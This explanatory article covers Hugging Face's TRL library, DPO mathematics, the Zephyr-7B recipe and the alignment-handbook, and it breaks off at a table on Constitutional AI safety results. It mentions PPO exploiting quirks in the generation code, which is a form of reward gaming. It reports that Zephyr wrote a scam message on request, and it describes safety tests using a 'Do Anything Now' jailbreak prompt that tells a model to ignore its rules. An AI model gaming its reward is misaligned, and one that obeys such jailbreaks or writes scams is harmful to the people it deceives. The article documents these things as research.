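# TRL in open model recipes: Zephyr, the alignment-handbook and SmolLM

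## What TRL does and how preference training works

TRL is an open-source library for training language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for anyone to download, maintains it. The initials originally stood for Transformer Reinforcement Learning, after the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Developers use TRL for post-training, the training that turns a model that can only predict text into an assistant or a reasoning model. Hugging Face staff used it for Zephyr-7B, a 2023 chat model, and later for the SmolLM family of small models. They published the data and settings along with the models.

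### From text prediction to an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with several more questions, because either could plausibly follow on a web page. A model that predicts text well can also give bad advice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should not assert half of the time.

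In Hugging Face's December 2022 explainer *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors say that writing a formula to score text for truthfulness or creativity "seems intractable". People can, however, write good answers and pick the better of two answers. Post-training uses both abilities.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the written answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, the loss is

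$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the response and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. The sum is the log-probability of the whole response, so lowering the loss means making the example more probable, token by token. This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to different text. Developers often leave the user's words out of the sum and train on the assistant's words alone.

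SFT is limited because it only shows the model responses to imitate, and nothing in the data marks one response as worse than another. Rafailov and colleagues also note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### Reward models and PPO

The older way to learn from such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with one marked chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

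$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred by a judge, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training the reward model minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

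The language model then trains against those scores. The goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can drift into gibberish that the reward model scores highly. The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely while limiting the size of each update.

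TRL began as a tool for this last stage alone. The release history in *TRL* (2026) by Leandro von Werra, the library's first listed author, starts on 30 March 2020. PyPI's package page for the July 2020 release, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, describes a PPO program that worked only with OpenAI's GPT-2. The user supplied prompts, responses and one number per response, and the number could come from a human, another model or a simple function.

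In TRL's first demonstration, GPT-2 received the opening words of a film review and had to finish it positively. BERT, an older language model trained here as a sentiment classifier, supplied the reward. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* reports that each cycle generated and scored 256 reviews, and that the run took about two hours on one graphics card. The program adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Even in this toy setting, PPO exploited quirks in the text generation code, which the developers investigated by plotting the log-probabilities.

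For almost three years, the library stayed close to that design. Version 0.2.0, released in January 2023, added support for other model families, according to the release notes on NewReleases, a site that tracks software versions. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the official documentation for the March 2023 version, still presents PPO as the way to train.

### The trainers of 2023

In early 2023, anyone running RLHF with TRL therefore had to train the SFT model and the reward model with other code. Version 0.4.2, released on 7 June 2023, added SFTTrainer and RewardTrainer to train these two models. According to NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.4.2*, the aim was to let users run RLHF projects from end to end. The release also added support for QLoRA, which saves memory by storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits.

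PPO remained a demanding final step. It needs the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and usually a value function, which predicts future reward, and it has to generate new text throughout the run. In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or sampling from the model during training. TRL's DPOTrainer, contributed by Kashif Rasul, came out on 2 August in version 0.5.0. The release notes, in NewReleases' *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, present not needing a reward model as the attraction. In Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library's developers wrote that parts of the PPO setup that had looked fundamental "suddenly looked optional".

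A TRL trainer is a fairly thin layer. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *DPO Trainer*, the user supplies a model and a dataset in which every row holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For the prompt "What color is the sky?", the chosen response might be "It is blue." and the rejected one "It is green." TRL puts the rows into the conversation format the model expects, splits them into tokens, computes the loss and logs the run's progress.

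Much of the rest comes from other libraries. Transformers, Hugging Face's collection of model code, loads the model and supplies a general Trainer class. SFTTrainer, RewardTrainer and DPOTrainer build on that class and inherit most of the loop that fetches batches, updates parameters and saves checkpoints. Accelerate lets the same script run on one graphics card or on many machines. DeepSpeed, from Microsoft, splits a large model's memory load across the cards. PEFT lets users train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged, so they can train larger models on modest hardware.

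### The DPO loss

TRL's own contribution to a DPO run is thus mainly the data handling and this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs in the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model, usually the SFT model, gives to the same response. The difference between their logarithms, $\Delta_c$, is the log-ratio of the chosen response. It is positive if the response has become more likely since the start of DPO and negative if less likely. $\Delta_r$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The positive number $\beta$ scales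 $\Delta_c - \Delta_r$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula looks like an ordinary classifier's loss, but it follows from the RLHF objective, which was the surprising result of the 2023 paper. Lambert lays out the argument in four steps in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

1. Solve the reward objective on paper. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty is $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In words, take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question.
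2. Turn the equation around to express the reward through the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
3. Insert this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel.
4. Put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and minimize the negative log-probability of the preferences in the dataset. The result is the DPO loss.

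Beta is the same constant as in the KL penalty. The larger it is, the closer it keeps the trained model to the reference model. The derivation relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and describes the best possible model, which a finite training run on a fixed set of pairs may not reach.

### One pair, worked through

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss for a single preference pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 8, the scaled margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times (5 - (-8)) = 1.3$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1.3)$, about 0.241. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same changes would give a margin of 0.13 and a loss of about 0.630, and the log-probabilities would have to change ten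 times as much to reach the same loss as with $\beta = 0.1$.

The margin also affects the size of each update. Each pair's contribution to the gradient, which determines how training moves the parameters, is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Here the weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.21 once the margin is 1.3, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin add little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

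Now suppose that the log-probability of the chosen response *falls* by 3 and that of the rejected response falls by 16. The margin is $0.1 \times (-3 + 16)$, again 1.3, and the loss is again 0.241, even though the chosen response is now about 20 times less likely than it was before training. The loss is the same because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. The difference would show up in TRL's logs, where the chosen response's implicit reward, which is beta times its log-ratio, would be 0.5 in the first case and −0.3 in the second.

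### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The second case is common. Hugging Face notes in its documentation that DPO typically works by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) reports a run in which the log-probability of chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of rejected responses from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6, which is a large improvement as measured by the loss.

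Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the two responses lose must go to other text. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. When they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

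The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the drop to the chosen and rejected responses being too similar in the model's internal representation, so that making the rejected response less likely also made the chosen one less likely. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

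*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. It proves that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best model gives every response in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its original probability. This result applies to ideal solutions, but the paper's experiments are consistent with it. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% continued to lose it.

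A model can improve under DPO even as the exact wording of a chosen response becomes less likely, because that response is only one of many acceptable answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows a more worrying pattern in Pythia-410M, a small research model, where probability concentrates on outputs that were already very likely. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of a better assistant, and developers have to test the model itself. Later variants of DPO, including the anchored preference optimization that TRL now offers, also control whether each response's probability rises or falls.

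### From a loss to a recipe

A recipe is the base model, datasets, training scripts and settings needed to reproduce a trained model. The loss is only a small part of it. The same DPOTrainer can produce a good or a poor assistant depending on the preference pairs, the value of beta and the SFT model that training starts from.

In August 2023 TRL had a DPO trainer, but good recipes for it were scarce. Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Human preference data was also expensive. According to Hugging Face's 2022 explainer, the usual amount was around 50,000 labelled comparisons, likely more than academic labs could afford. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most open models called "aligned" had only been through SFT. By his account, it took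 until about the fall of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work, with preferences from a strong AI model instead of humans. Zephyr-7B was among the first successful examples.

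## Zephyr-7B, 2023

Hugging Face's H4 team presented Zephyr-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, in October 2023. The team wanted to turn a small open model into a good assistant without any human-labelled data, so it used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the example conversations and GPT-4 to judge the responses. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) calls the two training stages distilled SFT and distilled DPO.

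Zephyr-7B was trained with the ordinary SFT and DPO losses, and "distilled" refers only to where the data comes from. In distilled SFT, a teacher model writes responses that the student learns to imitate. In distilled DPO, the teacher scores responses from a range of models, and the student learns from those scores. The team started from Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, which they considered the best model of its size, and used TRL for both stages.

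### Cleaning UltraChat

The SFT data came from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated across 30 topics and 20 types of text. The H4 team first trained on all of it, but the resulting model capitalized words incorrectly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

Both habits came from the data. The team used truecasing, a set of rules for restoring capital letters, to fix capitalization errors in about 5% of the dataset. It then applied several filters to keep helpful dialogues and remove the unwanted disclaimers. About 200,000 dialogues remained, or 14% of the original. Tunstall and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the model trained on the full set, so it is unclear how much the filtering helped beyond removing these faults.

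### Turning UltraFeedback into pairs

For the DPO stage the team used UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built from 63,967 prompts in six existing datasets. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models to respond from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so that a family's writing style would not reveal the quality of a response. To add variety, each response followed a randomly chosen principle in the system prompt.

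GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 responses in two ways. In one pass, it scored the four responses to each prompt together, from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given written criteria for every score and had to explain its ratings. In another pass, it critiqued each response separately and gave it a single overall score.

DPO needs two responses per prompt, so the H4 team had to discard two of the four. Tunstall and colleagues report that they marked the response with the highest mean score as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. If the mean scores were 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 1.5, the first response would be chosen and each of the others would have a one in three chance of being rejected.

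The team decided against always using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one "to encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging", although doing so would have given a clearer contrast. Easy pairs carry little weight in the DPO loss, so the model could soon stop learning much from a dataset full of them. The team did not publish a comparison run with the lowest-scored responses.

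### The settings

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 200,000 dialogues | About 62,000 pairs |
| Peak learning rate | 2e-5 | 5e-7 |
| Schedule | Cosine, 10% warmup | Linear, 10% warmup |
| Batch size | 512 sequences | 32 pairs |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1 | 3 |
| Beta | Not used | 0.1 |

The DPO learning rate was one-fortieth of the SFT rate. For SFT, the team packed dialogues into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each update covered about a million tokens. Both stages trained all of the model's weights, using AdamW without weight decay. A run typically took 2 to 4 hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

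With 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 32, one epoch would take 2,000 updates and three epochs 6,000. The actual number was slightly lower. The last entry in the training log on Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card is at step 5,800 and epoch 2.99, which works out to about 1,940 updates per epoch, or about 62,000 training pairs.

### Chat scores in 2023

The team relied mainly on two chat tests, both graded by GPT-4. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight areas that include writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10. The second test, AlpacaEval, has 805 single-turn instructions. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 compared each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score was the percentage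 of comparisons the tested model won.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7B | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | 6.84 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7B | 6.19 | 87.83 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70B | 7.71 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 70B | – | 95.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.28 |

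Zephyr had the best scores of any open 7B model the team compared. The headline result was on MT-Bench, where it beat Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained on a great deal of human feedback. Llama2-Chat-70B was ahead by 2 points on AlpacaEval, a gap that Tunstall and colleagues put within two standard deviations. WizardLM-70B, fine-tuned only with distilled SFT, beat Zephyr on MT-Bench, so DPO did not make up for size in every comparison.

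Zephyr was much weaker in mathematics and coding than the proprietary models. The model card lists a score of 12.74% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The weakness in mathematics also appears in one of the paper's examples, which Tunstall and colleagues label as cherry-picked. A startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half the previous year's amount in each following year. The SFT model gave the two-year total as $16,000, while the DPO model correctly answered $12,000. Asked about the third year, the DPO model correctly calculated that year's investment as $2,000 but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

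Size also counted on tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Zephyr scored 61.44% and Llama2-Chat-70B 69.83%.

### What SFT and DPO each added

To separate the effects of the stages, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch for each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
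| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07 |

Most of Zephyr-7B's performance came from SFT. After one epoch on UltraChat, the model was within about 0.2 points of Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench. One epoch of DPO then added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.42 points on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval gain was well within the margin of error of about 1.2 points on each score, though Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both benchmarks. The final model, with three epochs of DPO, gained more on both.

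The third row is a control, in which imitating the best UltraFeedback responses lowered both scores. The gain from DPO therefore seems to depend on the comparison between good and worse responses, rather than on UltraFeedback simply containing better responses than UltraChat.

DPO without SFT failed because the model never properly learned the chat template, the markers that show where the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. When the team asked it about overtaking someone in a race, the model answered correctly but then kept printing empty system, user and assistant markers. The DPO loss probably does little to teach the template, because it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and both use the same format. SFT trains the model directly on complete, correctly formatted turns.

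### Overfitting that did not hurt

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign that it has memorized them. The logged training loss was about 0.50 near the end of the first epoch, dropped to 0.09 as soon as the second pass over the same pairs began, and finished below 0.01. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out pairs rose from a low of 0.50 to 0.75.

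That final figure is worse than the 0.693 of a model before any DPO training, yet the trained model ranked 78% of the held-out pairs correctly. This is possible because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A pair ranked wrongly by a margin of 3 adds about 3.05 to the total, compared with about 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by the same margin. During training, the margins grew for wrong rankings as well as right ones.

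The log also records the likelihood displacement described earlier. By the end, the average log-probability of the held-out chosen responses had fallen by about 45, and that of the rejected ones by about 83.

Neither effect lowered the chat scores. Tunstall and colleagues tried several combinations and got their best model from one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. When they trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, however, longer DPO training made the results worse. Three epochs of DPO worked for this model and data, and they chose it based on GPT-4's grades.

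### GPT-4 as both teacher and judge

GPT-4 scored the training data and also graded both chat tests, so DPO trained Zephyr toward the preferences of the model that later graded it. Tunstall and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation, noting that GPT-4 is known to favor models distilled from it, as well as long responses even when they may be wrong.

There was some reason to trust the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also measured several weaknesses:

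- GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when they swapped the order of two similar answers. This matters less for Zephyr's scores, because MT-Bench grades responses one at a time and AlpacaEval randomizes the order.
- GPT-4 fell for answers padded with a reworded copy of their own list in 8.7% of cases, against 91.3% for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.
- On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution to consult, it did so in 3.
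- GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, though the data was too limited to establish a bias toward itself.

A stronger judge may not solve the problem of self-preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites later work in which self-preference was not strongly related to a judge's ability.

Length was a bigger problem than the padding test suggested. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed and compared the results with its normal answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. They then used a regression to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. Open models trained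 with RLHF fell furthest. Zephyr's 90.60% comes from the uncorrected 2023 test, so it probably includes some reward for length.

The Zephyr paper has no human evaluation that could settle whether the gains exist only in GPT-4's judgment. The nearest evidence concerns another model, UltraLM-13B, which Cui and colleagues trained with PPO using a reward model built from UltraFeedback. Across 266 comparisons on three tests, GPT-4 gave it an average win rate of 67.3% and human judges gave it 64.3%. They disagreed more on the UltraChat questions, where GPT-4 put the win rate at 61.0% and people put it at 46.3%. It therefore seems unlikely that gains from this kind of data exist only in GPT-4's judgment, but a single GPT-4 score can be far from the human one.

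### No safety training

The H4 team's name stands for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", but Zephyr's training addressed only helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues write that they did not consider whether the model produced harmful output or illegal advice. Cui and colleagues had also deliberately left safety conversations out of UltraFeedback.

Cleaning the data may have made the model less cautious. According to the model card, removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text on request. When the team asked for a scam text message, both the SFT and DPO models wrote one, though the DPO model added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

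*Helpful or Safe?*, a later analysis, suggests that the labels favor helpfulness. It rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the dataset's choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases, while one trained to judge safety matched it in 45.2%. Random guessing would give 50%, so by that measure the labels look nearly unrelated to safety, and only slightly opposed to it. High chat scores were therefore little evidence of whether Zephyr was safe to deploy.

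### Problems in UltraFeedback

Some of Zephyr's training prompts came from TruthfulQA, a test on which the team reported results. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Cui and colleagues had put all of its questions into UltraFeedback. They had searched for overlaps with AlpacaEval and two other chat tests, removed 48 examples, and advised users to check any other benchmarks themselves. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the Zephyr paper, later reported the TruthfulQA overlap on Hugging Face's model leaderboard, under the username natolambert, in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He wrote that it probably gave Zephyr an unrealistic boost. Zephyr's TruthfulQA score of 57.44%, against 44.92% for Llama2-Chat-70B, is therefore not good evidence that Zephyr was more truthful.

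Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, found a different fault. While sorting the chosen responses by score, its staff came across bad answers with an overall score of 10, the maximum, even though GPT-4's written critiques of them were highly negative. Argilla reports about 2,000 problematic examples in its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*.

Sources differ on which score the H4 team used to build its pairs. The Zephyr paper refers to the highest mean score, which suggests the team averaged the four separate ratings. Argilla reports that the team used the overall score from the critique pass, the one with the errors. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also describes the published pairs as based on the overall score. Argilla's account is probably right, because Argilla had examined the data and discussed it with the H4 team.

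Argilla then trained Notus-7B from Zephyr's SFT model with the same DPO recipe, but selected the chosen response by the mean of the four ratings. This changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts, far more than the faulty scores alone could explain. GPT-4's two ways of scoring also often favored different responses.

The effect on chat scores was small. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.42% on AlpacaEval, compared with Zephyr's 90.60%. Either the recipe works despite a good deal of disagreement about which response is best, or these tests are too coarse to detect the difference. Cui and colleagues' reward models had predicted human preferences slightly more accurately when trained on the separate ratings (71.0%) than on the overall scores (69.9%).

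*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that UltraFeedback, despite these faults, was the best overall of the preference datasets tested. The paper also compared pairs built from the responses of strong, middling and weak models, using 10,000 prompts for each group, and found little difference in the results. GPT-4's choice between responses seemed to matter more than which models had written them.

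In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO on the original pairs raised a model's score by 7.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the test, and by 3.7 points on GSM8K. The score fell by 0.1 points on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows explicit instructions. The largest gain was again on the test that uses a model as judge.

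## The alignment-handbook and the papers that used its setup, 2023 to 2026

On 10 November 2023, about two weeks after the Zephyr paper appeared, Hugging Face published the model's training code in a repository called the alignment-handbook. According to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alignment-handbook* index page, the repository was created because there were few public resources on how to train models with preference data, what data to collect or which metrics to use. The description cites work on InstructGPT and Llama 2 as evidence that such data could make models more helpful and safer.

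The handbook also gave academic researchers a ready-made experimental setup. They could take Zephyr's SFT model, data and scripts, replace DPO with a new loss, and report the difference in results.

### How a run fits together

The handbook has little training code of its own. Each stage has a short Python script that loads the data, applies the chat template and hands everything to a TRL trainer. A YAML file, which is a plain text list of settings, names the starting model and dataset and gives the learning rate, beta, batch size and number of epochs. A separate YAML file tells Accelerate how to spread the work over the graphics cards. In the early versions, this command ran Zephyr's DPO stage:

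```
accelerate launch \
  --config_file recipes/accelerate_configs/deepspeed_zero3.yaml \
  scripts/run_dpo.py recipes/zephyr-7b-beta/dpo/config_full.yaml
```

Here `deepspeed_zero3.yaml` is the Accelerate file, which turns on DeepSpeed. Users can override a setting by adding it to the command, for example `--beta=0.05`.

With less memory, they can choose a settings file for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adjusts it:

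$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the matrices $A$ and $B$ are, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training changes about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of that total. LoRA also saves memory in DPO because the frozen weights can serve as the reference model. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 1e-5 for adapters, which is 20 times the rate in Zephyr's full DPO run.

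The handbook's later Zephyr recipe differs from the paper's. According to Hugging Face's instructions, a bug in the learning rate schedule of TRL's SFTTrainer had ended training early, and UltraFeedback contained the faulty scores Argilla had found. After correcting for both, the team matched Zephyr's performance with one epoch of DPO and a beta of 0.01, instead of three epochs and 0.1.

### What Hugging Face added, and what it left out

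The project description lists six techniques. Four have scripts: continued pretraining, SFT, DPO and ORPO (which combines SFT and preference training). The other two are reward modeling and rejection sampling, in which a model generates several responses and trains on the best. Ecosyste.ms does not list either among the steps the scripts cover. Hugging Face also planned guides on how DPO works and how to collect human preferences, but the project description still calls them work in progress.

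The alignment-handbook added six new recipes between January and August 2024, including one for the coding assistant StarChat2 15B. Additions then slowed to one in November 2024 and one in July 2025, both for the SmolLM family. The project depended heavily on Lewis Tunstall, who had written 50 of the 103 commits counted in 2025.

In May 2026, beam, an automated tracker of AI projects, listed *huggingface/alignment-handbook* with 5,600 GitHub stars and a last commit about a month earlier, but labelled the project "dying". The handbook was still receiving some maintenance, although the burst of new recipes had ended long before.

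### DPO, IPO and KTO

In January 2024, Hugging Face used the handbook to compare DPO with two newer losses that TRL had recently added. Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Google DeepMind, addresses a weakness in the DPO loss. If a dataset always prefers one response to another, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between them indefinitely. IPO sets a finite target for the gap instead:

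$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The symbols have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) reproduces an example with three options from the IPO paper. In that example, DPO drove the probability of the best option close to 1 regardless of regularization strength, while the final probabilities under IPO depended on it.

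Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each response. It pushes good responses above a moving baseline and bad ones below it. For this comparison, Hugging Face split existing pairs into good and bad responses, so the test did not use KTO's main advantage, the ability to learn from unpaired data.

The team trained two models built on Mistral 7B. It trained Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback, and it trained OpenHermes-2.5, a stronger chat model, on about 13,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, GPT-4 had written the chosen response and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had written the rejected one. According to *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the team kept the learning rate fixed and tried ten values of beta, 0.01 and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. With two models and three losses, that made 60 runs, which the team scored on MT-Bench.

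In the first published results, IPO came last. On Zephyr, it did worse than the starting model at all but one value of beta. The researchers behind IPO then helped Hugging Face find an error in TRL. The code summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of averaging them.

With a beta of 0.1, the target gap is 5. Suppose DPO-style training has opened a total gap of 13 between two responses of 200 tokens each. Because 13 is far above the target, the faulty loss narrows the gap. The correct loss divides 13 by 200, which gives 0.065, and so keeps widening the gap. At a beta of 0.9, the faulty loss had a target gap of only 0.56 for the entire response, so the model could barely move from where it started.

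Hugging Face fixed the loss and repeated the runs, which changed the main result. It reported that IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired data. TRL's release notes, *DPO important fixes*, describe the IPO results as consistent after the correction.

The corrected comparison still did not produce a general winner. Argilla observed that IPO's advantage on Zephyr did not carry over to OpenHermes, and called for more experiments. Results also depended heavily on beta. All three losses did best on Zephyr at 0.01, while on OpenHermes the best values were 0.6 for DPO, 0.3 for KTO and 0.01 for IPO. Preference training added only about 0.3 points to OpenHermes's MT-Bench score. The winner was the best of ten runs on an 80-question test, which makes small differences hard to trust.

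The runs were harder to check than to repeat. In May 2024, a user reported in a GitHub issue that they could not find the promised model weights.

### New data: Constitutional AI

Hugging Face's February 2024 recipe kept the SFT and DPO losses but changed the data by adapting Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model with written principles. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes how Mistral-7B-Instruct first answered a harmful question, such as how to steal a phone from a shop. The team then gave the model a principle and had it critique and rewrite its answer. They used the rewritten answer as an SFT example and as the chosen response in DPO, with the original answer as the rejected response.

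In Anthropic's version, a model also compares pairs of new responses, and those judgments train a reward model. Hugging Face skipped this step and used the rewrites directly. Emergent Behaviour's *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face* (2025), a walk-through of the recipe, calls this a "handy cheat" that saves computing time. It also meant that no judge checked whether each rewrite was better, and the team found that the small model sometimes missed harmful content in its own answers.

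The prompts came from about 42,600 attempts by Anthropic's annotators to provoke bad behavior. Half went to SFT and half to DPO, mixed with UltraChat and UltraFeedback to keep the model helpful. To measure safety, the team counted how many of ten harmful prompts the model handled without producing undesirable content. The team repeated the test with a "Do Anything Now" prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules.

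| Model | Plain prompt | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
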